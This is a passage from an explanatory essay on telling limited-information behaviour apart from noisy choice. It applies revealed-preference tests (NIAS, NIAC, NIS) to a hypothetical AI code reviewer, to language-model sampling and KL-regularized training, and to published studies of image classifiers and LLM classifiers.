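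|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited information, mutual information cost | 73.1% | 88.1% | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Noisy utility, fixed logit noise | 73.1% | 88.1% | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Limited information, fixed capacity | 73.1% | 73.1% | Holds | Holds | Holds |

For the first two agents, applying the higher accuracy at the lower payoff would raise earnings from 0.731 to 0.881, so their choices violate NIS. Swapping the two patterns would lower total earnings from 2.493 to 2.343, so NIAC holds. A rise in accuracy therefore rules out only fixed capacity. Caplin and Dean concede that random utility could also explain the rise in accuracy in their incentive experiment.

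The same problem arises with other kinds of noise and with more than two options. In each state, a noisy-utility agent's choice probabilities are the slopes of its convex surplus function W. If the payoffs change between problems but the menu, prior and noise stay the same, a standard property of convex functions implies that exchanging the choice probabilities between problems can't raise the total average payoff. This is the NIAC inequality, as long as the agent wouldn't also gain by replacing one option with another after the exchange. So in this kind of experiment, NIAC can show that an agent fits neither theory, but it can't distinguish between the two.

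A more elaborate experiment by Caplin and Dean has the same limitation. It had four equally likely states, with 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls, and the reward for a correct answer could differ between the lower pair and the higher pair. Students answered correctly in the lower pair 77.3% of the time when a correct answer there paid $10, compared with 66.9% when it paid $1 (p = 0.02). Costly learning predicts this improvement, but so does noisy utility, because the same noise reverses a $10 difference less often than a $1 difference. An agent with fixed capacity could also improve on the lower pair by shifting attention away from the higher pair.

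Unchanged accuracy is also ambiguous. If the reviewer's noise doubled whenever its payoffs doubled, for example because it judged each payoff relative to the largest on offer, its accuracy would stay at 73.1% and it would satisfy NIS even though it knew the state perfectly. Such a reviewer differs from the noisy-utility agent whose noise is fixed, but an engineer who sees only unchanged accuracy can't rule it out.

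### When noise breaks NIAS

NIAS can separate the two agents when the odds are uneven. Suppose 800 of 1,000 changes are sound, and the noisy-utility reviewer with logit noise is still right 73.1% of the time in both states. It rejects 215 sound changes and 146 faulty ones, so the revealed posterior for "faulty" after a rejection is 146/361, or about 40%. The reviewer fails NIAS because accepting those 361 changes would be correct 215 times, compared with 146 for rejecting them. A limited-information agent that knew the payoffs and the odds would never reject changes that were more likely to be sound than faulty, whatever its information cost.

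Let m be the share of sound changes and p the noisy-utility agent's accuracy in both states. Rejecting is best at its revealed posterior when (1 − m)p ≥ m(1 − p), or p ≥ m. Accepting is best at its revealed posterior when mp ≥ (1 − m)(1 − p), or p ≥ 1 − m. The agent therefore satisfies NIAS only if its accuracy is at least as high as the share of the more common state.

| Share of sound changes | Probability that a rejected change is faulty | NIAS |
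|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | Holds |
| 60% | 64.4% | Holds |
| 70% | 53.8% | Holds |
| 80% | 40.5% | Fails |
| 90% | 23.2% | Fails |

If a correct decision pays x, the logit agent's accuracy is e^x/(1 + e^x), and the condition when sound changes are more common becomes

x ≥ log(m/(1 − m)).

At 80%, the right-hand side is 1.386, so the noisy-utility agent fails the test at a payoff of 1 but passes at a payoff of 2, where its accuracy of 88.1% exceeds 80%. Noise is therefore easier to detect with low stakes and uneven odds. Caplin and colleagues cite a related result by Caplin and Martin for *quantal response equilibrium*, a model of games in which players choose better options more often but make random errors. Choices in this model satisfy NIAS only if the noise is small.

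Uneven payoffs can have the same effect when sound and faulty changes are equally likely. Suppose the payoff is 1 for accepting a sound change and 0.3 for rejecting a faulty one. The logit agent then rejects 57.4% of the faulty changes and 26.9% of the sound ones. For every 100 changes of each kind, its rejections yield a total payoff of 0.3 × 57.4, or 17.2, while accepting the same changes would have yielded 26.9.

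Adding a third option gives an even simpler test. Suppose the reviewer can also pass a change to a human for a payoff of 0.4, while correct and incorrect decisions still have payoffs of 1 and 0. Whatever the reviewer believes, the better of accepting and rejecting has an expected payoff of at least 0.5, so a limited-information agent would never pass the change on. The logit agent does so with probability e^0.4/(e + 1 + e^0.4), or 28.6%, in both states. Any other noisy-utility agent whose shocks can be of any size will also sometimes pass the change on, which violates NIAS.

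In Dean and Neligh's experiment with changing odds, the pooled choices clearly satisfied NIAS when one state had a probability of 50%, 60% or 75%. At 85%, students who gave the less likely answer were right only about half the time, which is the lowest accuracy that NIAS allows, and 11% of students significantly violated the condition. If the students had been as accurate as they were at even odds, as fixed values and fixed noise would imply, those answers would have been right only about 35% of the time.

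Failing NIAS doesn't show that the agent knew the state. A reviewer's errors could come from both reading the code imperfectly and choosing with some noise. Passing NIAS doesn't show that the agent was unsure either, since the noisy-utility agent passes at even odds. To get evidence against noisy utility, the engineer still needs to change the odds or the menu.

### If the agent has other payoffs or odds in mind

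All three conditions assume that the analyst knows the payoffs and the prior that guide the agent. The engineer knows what the code reviewer was told, but the reviewer may have acted on something else. Suppose 80% of the changes are sound, but the reviewer still believes that half are. With a mutual information cost and λ = 1, it plans for even odds and is right 73.1% of the time in both states, like the noisy-utility agent. It therefore also fails NIAS at the true odds, even though it has limited information and no noise in its utility. Dean and Neligh acknowledge this problem in their own experiment, where they told the students the odds but couldn't be sure that every student had taken them in.

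The engineer's announced payoffs may be wrong in a similar way. Suppose the reviewer values rejecting a faulty change R times as much as accepting a sound one. At 80%, its 146 correct rejections are worth more than the 215 acceptances it gave up if R is above 1.47, and its acceptances remain best if R is below 10.87. The noisy-utility agent's choices therefore satisfy NIAS for any R between these limits, so an engineer who doesn't know R can't tell noise from a strong dislike of merging bugs. Caplin and Dean extend their conditions to unknown payoffs and priors, but the extended conditions rule out far fewer choices, though still some.

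No belief about the code makes the option that pays 0.4 the best choice, so the engineer doesn't need to know what odds the reviewer has in mind. The reviewer's own payoffs still matter, since a reviewer that values a second opinion at more than 0.5 might sensibly pass a change to a human.

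## How trained policies depart from both models

The tests so far assume that the code reviewer either chooses what to learn or adds noise to fixed values. If the reviewer is a language model, its choices come from a trained *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training determines how the network scores the possible answers, and a sampling rule picks one. Although the sampling rule has exactly the form of a noisy-utility model, and a common training objective has almost the form of rational inattention, a trained reviewer can behave like neither agent.

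### Sampling as Gumbel noise

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The usual sampling rule, *softmax*, picks token i with a probability proportional to exp(score(i)/T), where T is the *temperature*. As Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, this is exactly an additive random utility model. The language model picks the token with the highest value of

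score(i) + T × ε(i),

where the ε(i) are the logit model's extreme value shocks, also known as Gumbel noise. Suppose the code reviewer answers with a single token and scores the right verdict 1 higher than the wrong one. It is then right 73.1% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88.1% of the time at 0.5.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that most modern inference engines, the programs that run trained models, sample by drawing a Gumbel number for each token, multiplying it by the temperature, adding it to the token's score and picking the token with the largest total. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this method suits graphics chips because it avoids sorting the tokens or adding up their probabilities one by one.

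The match is exact, but the engineer can learn little from it about the reviewer's preferences, because it holds for any scores, including those of an untrained network that produces gibberish. The noise comes from the decoder, the software that picks tokens, so a provider can double it by changing one setting without touching the network. With a fixed random seed, the same shocks recur on every run, so the engineer could hold them constant while adding an option to the menu. If a one-token verdict then switches from "reject" to "accept", the scores have almost certainly changed.

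The scores can reflect stable preferences only if they are consistent across prompts. Within a single prompt, they automatically give a transitive ranking and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, as in any logit model. But changing the menu changes the prompt, so the network can give the old options new scores. Buchanan and Foster therefore test the usual axioms of choice rather than assuming them, and they find that moving an option or adding a clearly worse one can change the scores.

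A score gap also doesn't have to measure a difference in value. A network trained to predict verdicts might give "accept" a probability of 73.1% because that is its estimated probability that the change is sound. Its score gap is also 1, but the gap reflects uncertainty about the code. If the network's estimates are accurate, sampling gives the right verdict with probability 0.731² + 0.269², or 60.7%.

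| What a score gap of 1 reflects | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Accuracy at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A difference in value, with the state known | 73.1% | 100% |
| A belief that is right 73.1% of the time | 60.7% | 73.1% |

### What remains at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the decoder picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, which is called *greedy decoding*. Any remaining errors come from the scores, so greedy decoding seems a simple way to remove the noise and see what the network has learned.

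In practice, greedy decoding doesn't always produce the same output. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one large model on the same prompt produced 80 different outputs. Outputs can vary because computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The engineer may also be unable to use greedy decoding. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* that providers serve production models at a hidden temperature that the user can't set.

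Greedy decoding also hides changes in the scores that are too small to reverse a verdict. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) measured such changes in models that judge images and text. When altering the prompt, for instance by adding an incorrect judgment, did not change the decision, the answer probabilities still moved by an average of 2.9 to 9.0 percentage points in models built for quick decisions and 6.1 to 15.8 points in the backbone models.

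*Top-p* sampling lies between these extremes. It keeps only the most likely tokens, enough to reach a total probability such as 90%. With two verdicts and a 90% threshold, the reviewer never picks the wrong one once the score gap exceeds log 9, or about 2.2. Its errors would stop abruptly at that gap, whereas a logit agent's errors become gradually rarer as the gap grows.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

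Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the network so that its answers earn more reward. For the code reviewer, the reward r could be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A common version also penalises the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. In each state s, the policy π maximises its average reward minus β times the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

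sum over i of π(i | s) log(π(i | s)/ref(i | s)).

The divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference and positive otherwise, and β sets how much it counts.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few steps. A small increase in the probability of answer i changes the objective at the rate

r(i, s) − β[log(π(i | s)/ref(i | s)) + 1].

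At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, or the policy could gain by shifting probability from one answer to another. So log π(i | s) equals log ref(i | s) + r(i, s)/β plus a constant, and since the probabilities add up to 1,

π(i | s) = ref(i | s) exp(r(i, s)/β) divided by the sum of ref(j | s) exp(r(j, s)/β) over all answers j.

*EXACT* (2026) points out that the objective is strictly concave, so it has no other optimum, but real training may not reach the optimum. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), many algorithms developers use optimise only an approximation of the objective.

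This is the modified logit formula with β in place of λ and the reference in place of P(i). But the inattentive agent's P(i) must equal its own average behaviour, whereas the developer fixes the reference. The two penalties also differ. A reviewer that accepts every change without looking uses no information, so its mutual information penalty is zero. If the reference gives both verdicts equal probability, the same behaviour has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.693.

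Suppose 80% of the changes are sound, the reference policy is uniform, β is 1 and the network can observe whether each change is sound. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each state, neither of which depends on the share of sound changes. The trained policy is right 73.1% of the time in both states, the same as the noisy-utility agent with fixed logit noise, so it also fails NIAS. A rationally inattentive agent with λ = 1 would instead accept every change.

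The apparent amount of noise depends on both training and decoding. With a uniform reference, sampling at temperature T gives log odds of r/(βT) for a correct verdict. Accuracy of 73.1% could come from a β of 1 and a temperature of 1, or from a β of 2 and a temperature of 0.5. Neither β nor T measures how much the reviewer "cares" about faulty code.

A real reference policy is seldom uniform, and it responds to the whole prompt. Suppose it gives three-quarters of the probability to whichever verdict the prompt lists first. After training with β = 1, the reviewer accepts 89.1% of the sound changes and rejects 47.5% of the faulty ones when "accept" comes first. When "reject" comes first, it accepts 47.5% of the sound changes and rejects 89.1% of the faulty ones. The odds of accepting differ by a factor of nine between the two orders. Training with a larger reward doesn't change that factor,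 although it has less effect on the verdicts once the reviewer is nearly always right. Fixed values can't produce this pattern, and an inattentive agent has no reason to respond to the order if the order carries no information.

Pretrained models can have even stronger order effects. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open-weight models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. OLMo 2, with only pretraining, answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages when the options were in one order and for none when they were reversed.

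### Letting the reference follow the policy

The two formulas agree if the reference can be chosen to suit the policy. If the reference is the same in every state, the policy's average divergence from it equals the mutual information between state and action, plus the divergence of the policy's average behaviour from the reference. The best reference for a given policy is therefore its own average behaviour, which leaves only the mutual information as the penalty. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) use this result in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, and note that economists call the problem rational inattention.

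They solve it by alternately finding the best policy for the current reference and resetting the reference to that policy's average behaviour. Information theorists call this the *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm*. For the code reviewer at 80% sound changes, with β = 1 and a uniform starting reference, it runs as follows.

| Resets so far | Reference's weight on accepting | Accepts sound changes | Rejects faulty changes |
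|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 88.6% | 48.7% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 98.7% | 8.7% |
| Limit | 1 | 100% | 0% |

After the first round of training, the reviewer accepts 64% of all changes, because most of them are sound. Once the reference favours accepting, rejecting a faulty change departs further from it, so the next policy accepts more faulty changes. The process ends at the rational inattention solution. If 60% of changes were sound, the acceptance rate would instead settle at 71.6%, which is the inattentive reviewer's rate in that case.

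Each reset multiplies an option's weight by the prior average of exp(r/β) divided by the formula's denominator. This factor must not exceed 1 for an option the agent never chooses. For rejecting, it approaches 0.838 as the reference approaches full acceptance, so late in the process each reset removes about 16% of the remaining rejections. Engh, in *On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026), interprets the algorithm as a form of gradient ascent on the unconditional choice probabilities. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that it converges from any starting policy that gives every action some probability in every state. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero because the formula only multiplies its weight.

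The outcome depends on the reset using the average over states. If a developer instead made the whole trained policy the new reference, state by state, each round would multiply the odds of a correct verdict by e. Accuracy would rise from 73.1% to 88.1% to 95.3% and eventually approach 100%, regardless of what share of the changes were sound.

Researchers train agents with the mutual information penalty, mostly on tasks that don't involve language. In a task with many steps, the penalty is harder to compute because it requires an average over states, and the states an agent meets depend on its actions. Leibfried and Grau-Moya therefore compute the average from a separate, fixed distribution of states. Their algorithm for simulated robots performed competitively with *soft actor-critic*, a standard method that implicitly uses a fixed uniform reference, and beat it on at least one task, which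 involved a four-legged robot called Ant. More recently, *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an adaptive reference of this kind to model an agent with limited internal resources.

The agent in that model observes the state fully but is penalized for letting its actions depend on it. At temperature 1, a code reviewer trained this way when 60% of changes are sound has the same choice probabilities as the limited-information agent. At temperature zero it makes no errors, because the right verdict has the higher score whether the change is sound or not. Lowering the temperature couldn't eliminate the errors of a reviewer that had failed to find the bugs.

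### Training odds and test odds

Rational inattention assumes that the agent solves its problem again whenever the odds change. A deployed network usually has frozen weights, so any optimisation happened during training, at the odds used there. If the engineer changes the mix of code without telling the reviewer, the prompt for a given piece of code stays the same, so the reviewer responds to it as before, unless earlier reviews remain in the prompt and let it infer the new odds.

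Suppose the engineer trains three reviewers with β = 1 on a batch where 60% of the changes are sound. The first observes the state and has a uniform reference. The second observes the state and has a reference equal to its own average behaviour. The third also has a uniform reference, but it sees only a warning signal that is right 80% of the time. Each cell gives the share of sound changes accepted, then the share of faulty changes rejected.

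| Reviewer | Tested at 60% | Frozen, tested at 80% | Retrained at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference, sees the state | 73.1%, 73.1% | 73.1%, 73.1% | 73.1%, 73.1% |
| Reference equal to own average | 87.3%, 51.8% | 87.3%, 51.8% | 100%, 0% |
| Uniform reference, sees only the signal | 61.5%, 55.5% | 61.5%, 55.5% | 66.6%, 45.9% |

While their weights are frozen, all three reviewers look like noisy-utility agents with fixed values and noise. In the reviewer whose reference follows its own average, an information penalty at the old odds produces a constant of 0.927 that looks like a fixed taste for accepting. Only retraining shows that it isn't a fixed preference. The reviewer with the faulty signal has a reference that never moves, but it also changes when the engineer retrains it, because a warning is weaker evidence of a bug when bugs are rare. A response to retraining therefore suggests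 that information limits shaped the policy, but it doesn't show which kind of limit was involved.

Stating the new odds in the prompt is a different experiment because it changes the network's input. The effect depends on what training taught the network to do with such statements. A developer could train a reviewer on many batches with different stated odds and reward it for using them well. The weights would then encode a rule that adapts to the prompt, and the frozen reviewer's choices might look like those of an agent that optimises afresh each time. The same applies to stated payoffs. An engineer who wants to apply the tests of limited information to a language model needs to know how well the model responds to stated odds and payoffs.

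### Responses to stated odds

Laubrock tested this with six open-weight models, before and after the further training that turns them into assistants. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. With the evidence fixed, going from 20% to 80% should raise an ideal observer's log odds of answering "AI" by log 16, or 2.77. The pretrained models' log odds rose by 0.18 to 1.40. After further training, the increase was 3.67 to 10.93 for five of the six models, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the benchmark, and 1.21 for the other. The increases were larger after training partly because the trained models gave more extreme log odds in general.

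Shifts of this size rule out values that don't depend on the prior. A shift larger than the benchmark isn't necessarily a mistake, either. When the share of sound code rises from 50% to 60%, the log odds that a change is sound rise by only 0.405, but the rationally inattentive reviewer shifts by 0.927 because it also changes what it learns. But the language models' shifts depended too much on wording to fit this explanation well. One assistant, Gemma 3 4B, shifted by 10.65 when the prompt named the AI share first, but by only 5.61 when it named the human share first. Both wordings state the same odds, so a limited-information agent should respond to them the same way.

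Language models may use base rates better when asked to reason. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave two models a scenario about the jobs of doctors and nurses. The models used base rates "quite accurately", although their final probabilities deviated from the ideal. Laubrock instead measured the preference between two answer words, so the studies differ in both method and the models tested.

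### Responses to stated stakes

The costly-learning and noisy-utility models both predict that an agent that can abstain will answer fewer questions as the penalty for a wrong answer rises. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is more than k/(1 + k). For a penalty of 100, that threshold is about 99%.

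In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models of penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers, and the models still answered nearly everything. On a set of very hard questions, all ten models they list had negative average scores at penalties of 10 or more. Applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence would have raised its score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, by 0.31 to 0.69. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. These models date from 2025 or earlier and many were small, so newer and larger ones may do better. Stated confidence may also differ from whatever estimate guides the decision.

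In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separates the effect of the stakes from that of the wording. Moon prompted 12 versions of small open models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

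The flat response could be consistent with an agent that thought almost all its answers were more likely wrong than right. But without the extra line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose, and an agent that followed the rule with steady beliefs would never abstain less at a higher threshold. Moon cites an earlier study in which four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds, though at the 75% and 90% thresholds they still scored worse than if they had never answered.

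Training can improve the response, but it may teach only the cases it covers. Moon trained one model to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an unseen threshold of 30%, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%, when it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But asking this version to keep its replies to a few words raised the share it answered at 75% to 93%. Moon also reports that Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model responded weakly to a penalty stated in its prompt, whereas models trained separately for one penalty each did better at high penalties than a threshold applied from outside.

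Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues had more success with direct training. They asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, then varied only the losses from acting wrongly and from failing to act. Before training, the models acted against their stated probabilities and changed those probabilities when the prompt included losses. Training them to keep the probability and choose the action with the lower expected loss made them substantially more coherent, including in subject areas and wordings they hadn't seen. Stronger models may need less of this training. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found only small discrepancies between the strongest models' stated beliefs and their decisions in clinical diagnosis tasks.

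### Agents that can gather information

An agent that can open files and run tests fits the idea of costly learning more literally, because it can decide how much to find out even when its weights are frozen. *Value of Information* (2026) applies a rule from decision theory to agents that can ask for more information before they act. Under this rule, the value of a piece of information is how much it is expected to improve the final action, so the value rises with the stakes.

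Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct decision about a change and 0 for a wrong one, and running a test takes 0.3 points off its score but reveals for certain whether the change is sound. At even odds, an agent that hasn't read the change would be right half the time without the test, so the test adds 0.5 points on average and the agent should run it. If 80% of the changes are sound, accepting without looking is right 80% of the time, so the test adds only 0.2 and the agent should skip it. If the payoff for a correct decision then doubles, the test adds 0.4 and the agent should run it.

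In such an agent, decoding noise can also affect what the agent learns. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that drawing fresh Gumbel noise at each token amounts to sampling the whole answer one step at a time. An early draw may therefore determine whether the reviewer runs the tests. Suppose its score for giving a verdict immediately is 0.5 higher than its score for running the tests. At temperature 1, it runs them on 37.8% of the changes. If it is right 98.2% of the time after testing and half the time otherwise, its accuracy is 68.2%. At temperature zero, it never runs the tests and its accuracy falls to 50%, whereas a noisy-utility agent that knew the state would always be right.

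Training may also give the agent a fixed habit, such as running the tests on every change because that earned the most reward at the training odds. Its accuracy would then stay the same when the engineer changed the odds or the stakes, as if its capacity were fixed, even though it could use its tools to learn more or less.

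## Information-cost models tested on classifiers and content moderators

Training largely determines what information a network can extract from its inputs, so researchers who test whether networks act as if information is costly usually train several versions and compare their choices. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy made an early attempt in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021), applying the NIAS and NIAC conditions to networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The true class is the state, and the network's predicted class is its choice. For each of five network designs, they trained 20 networks for between 10 and 200 passes through the training images. They treated the 20 as agents with different utilities but the same information cost, and reported that every design satisfied both conditions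 by a large margin.

The test was easy to pass because the utilities weren't fixed in advance. A program searched for utilities and costs that satisfied the conditions, and could adjust about 2,000 numbers for each set of 20 networks. Suppose two classes are equally common, and one network is right 60% of the time and another 90%. The analyst can give a correct answer a utility of 1 for the first network and 2 for the second, and assume that the more accurate way of learning costs 0.4 more. Both networks then behave optimally, because the extra accuracy is worth only 0.3 to the first but 0.6 to the second. The same method works for any accuracies above one half.

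*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that the test is uninformative when the analyst knows neither the utilities nor the cost, and recommends requiring a margin. The margin rules out the trivial solution, in which utility is constant and information is free, but the two networks above also pass with a margin.

The reconstructed utilities don't look like stable preferences either. For the VGG16 network design, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy found utilities of 170.7 for recognising trucks and 1.4 for recognising ships, and concluded that the network gives trucks about 100 times the priority of ships. When they reduced the size of the training steps more slowly, the utilities became 11.9 for trucks and 146.0 for ships. They also used the method to predict each network's accuracy at new levels of noise in the training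 images, with a largest error of 5.9%. But the method interpolates between noise levels already in its data, so it may succeed only because accuracy changes smoothly with noise.

### Changing the loss instead of guessing the utility

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, removed this freedom by setting the payoffs. They retrained CheXNeXt, a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, with different *loss functions*. A loss function gives each prediction a number that training is meant to minimize, so the negative of the loss serves as the payoff.

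The network gives each X-ray a confidence score a between 0 and 1. Its loss is −β log a if the patient has pneumonia and −(1 − β) log(1 − a) if not. Caplin and colleagues set the weight β to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. When β is 0.99, the loss on pneumonia cases counts 99 times as much as the loss on other cases. An earlier version of the network used roughly this weight, because only 1.27% of the 112,120 X-rays have a pneumonia label.

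Caplin and colleagues turned the networks' predictions into choice data by treating each image's label as the state and its score as the chosen option. For each image and each weight, they averaged the scores of 96 networks that had trained without that image, to separate what the networks had learned from the randomness of training. The shares of images with each combination of score and label form the state-dependent choice data, in which the prior probability of pneumonia is 1.27%. The analysis assumes that the labels, which were generated automatically, are correct.

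Retraining with a new loss is like offering a person new stakes before they look at the evidence. If the researchers had changed the score at which a doctor should act after training, the decisions would have changed, but the network would have learned nothing new. The researchers also know the loss exactly, whereas a person in an experiment may care about more than the money.

The analogy is weaker for the overall size of the stakes. A learner with information costs should generally learn more if every loss doubles. But CheXNeXt trains with Adam, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so doubling every loss would make little difference. The relative weight the loss gives to the two kinds of patient matters more.

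### Small violations of NIS

If the probability of pneumonia given the network's information is γ, the network's expected loss is lowest when the odds of its score are β/(1 − β) times the odds of γ. With a weight of β = 0.99, an image with the average risk of 1.27% should get a score of 56%. Caplin and colleagues sorted the scores into ten equal groups and found that the pneumonia rates were close to those the formula implies. They take this as evidence for NIAS, which they call *loss calibration* in this setting.

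They then translated each network's scores into the best scores for each loss function and calculated how well the network would do under that function. The losses are in hundredths.

| Weight in the loss | Learning from 0.7 | Learning from 0.9 | Learning from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

If capacity is fixed, the network trained on each row's loss should have the lowest loss in that row. But the network trained at 0.7 has the lowest loss in all three rows, and Caplin and colleagues reject NIS (p = 0.001). This is evidence against the intuitive view that training selects the feasible function with the lowest loss.

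The missed gains are less than 0.1% of the loss at a weight of 0.9 and about 0.4% at 0.99. They are somewhat larger as a share of what the networks learned. At 0.99, giving every image the same score would produce a loss of about 1.54 at best, so using the images reduced the network's loss by 0.17. The missed gain of 0.005 is about 3% of that reduction.

The evidence on NIAC is weaker. Swapping what the networks at 0.7 and 0.9 learned would raise the first one's loss by 0.00255 and lower the second one's by 0.00253. NIAC holds because the rise is larger, but the difference is less than 1% of either change. When Caplin and colleagues resampled the data, NIAC held in only 53% of the samples. They argue that the test is powerful because any other assignment of learning to losses would have violated NIAC, but for these two networks the violation would have been just as small. The swap between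 the networks at 0.9 and 0.99 gives clearer support, with a rise of 0.0099 and a fall of 0.0045.

Caplin and colleagues explain the pattern with a *pseudo-cost*. The network acts as if learning has a cost, which may be unrelated to computing time. A lower weight on pneumonia puts more weight on healthy patients, who are far more common, so learning more becomes worthwhile. Caplin and colleagues compare the pseudo-cost to *implicit regularisation*, the idea that training favours simpler functions even when the loss doesn't reward simplicity.

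### A larger effect and a rival explanation

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found larger effects when they compared networks trained with a 99-to-1 weight on one class to networks trained without weights. They adjusted the second group's scores for the weights only after training. They also rescaled the weights so that a network predicting from class frequencies alone would start with the same loss either way.

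| Class with the extra weight | Loss with weighted training | Loss with weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Infiltration (another X-ray finding) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats, among ten classes | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees, among 100 classes | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

For pneumonia, the networks without weights did better in every run and after every pass through the data. The effect on final decisions was smaller. For cats, the utility of the resulting classifications rose by only 0.1%. The comparison also runs in only one direction, so it can reveal a violation of NIS but can't test NIAC.

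Autor and colleagues point out that a loss function affects both what a network learns and how it chooses a score. Suppose more learning would raise the probability of pneumonia for some image from 30% to 60%. Without weights, the best score also rises from 30% to 60%. If the loss weights missed pneumonia 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best score rises only from 97.7% to 99.3%, so the network gains less from learning the difference. An engineer who thinks that missing a bug is 99 times worse than a false alarm might therefore do better to train the code reviewer without weights and adjust its verdicts afterwards.

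A simpler statistical explanation is also possible. At a weight of 0.99 in the first study, the 1.27% of images with pneumonia carry 56% of the total weight. The network then depends heavily on fewer than 1,500 images, which could make what it learns less reliable even if learning has no cost. Autor and colleagues object to a related explanation because, if it were right, unweighted training should give better results even without adjusted scores, and they didn't find this. But unadjusted scores are optimized for a different loss, so their failure to do better doesn't show that weighted training learns as reliably.

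### Whether noisy utility could produce the X-ray results

As in the code review, violating NIS while satisfying NIAC doesn't rule out a noisy-utility agent. The match between scores and pneumonia rates is more informative. Suppose a network recognised every case of pneumonia but picked its score by adding logit noise to the negative of the loss. With any fixed amount of noise, its scores could match the rates that NIAS requires only if the two classes had equal weights and half the patients were ill. If the weights and noise stayed the same as in that case but only 1.27% of patients had pneumonia, just 0.07% of patients with a score of 5% would be ill. Caplin and colleagues also trained networks with equal weights, and those networks' scores roughly matched the true rates.

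A more elaborate noise distribution might fit better, but it would have to reproduce, at several weights, the scores that an uncertain agent would deliberately choose.

Averaging the networks' scores gives another reason to doubt noisy utility. Independent shocks should mostly cancel out over 96 networks, leaving ill and healthy patients with clearly different average scores. But the average scores did little to distinguish the two groups. At a weight of 0.7, giving every image the same score would produce a loss of about 0.040, and the networks reduced it only to 0.0375. Most of the remaining errors must come from something the networks share, such as details missing from the images or mistakes in the labels.

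These results favour limited information over noisy utility as the explanation for the averaged predictions. They don't show how noisy any single network is, because averaging removes most of that noise before the test.

### Hate speech with distorted spelling

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, extended the image-classifier approach to language models. They asked GPT-4o mini yes-or-no questions about product reviews, treated the answers as choices and the product's quality as the state, and again solved for the utilities. They concluded that the model behaves like a rationally inattentive agent. But the decision problems differed in the reviews' star ratings, which change the evidence rather than the payoffs, so this test has the same weakness.

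In *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, a paper from a student workshop, Zhao and Abdi (2026) instead assumed a payoff of 1 for every correct answer. They asked GPT-5.2, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 2.0 whether online comments were hate speech, which half of them were. They distorted the comments by scrambling, replacing, deleting or inserting characters, at 11 levels ranging from no words to every word.

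Zhao and Abdi's model has two stages. First, the distortion makes a hateful comment look harmless with probability q. Then a limited-information agent with a mutual information cost decides whether the distorted comment is hateful. They assume that q equals the share of distorted words raised to a power (the noise exponent), multiplied by a constant (the noise scale). They estimate a separate λ for each of the four language models, which share the same noise scale and exponent.

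| | Mostly replacement | Mostly scrambling | Equal mix | Equal mix, smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, GPT-5.2 | 0.399 | 0.380 | 0.345 | 0.625 |
| λ, GPT-3.5 | 0.416 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.559 |
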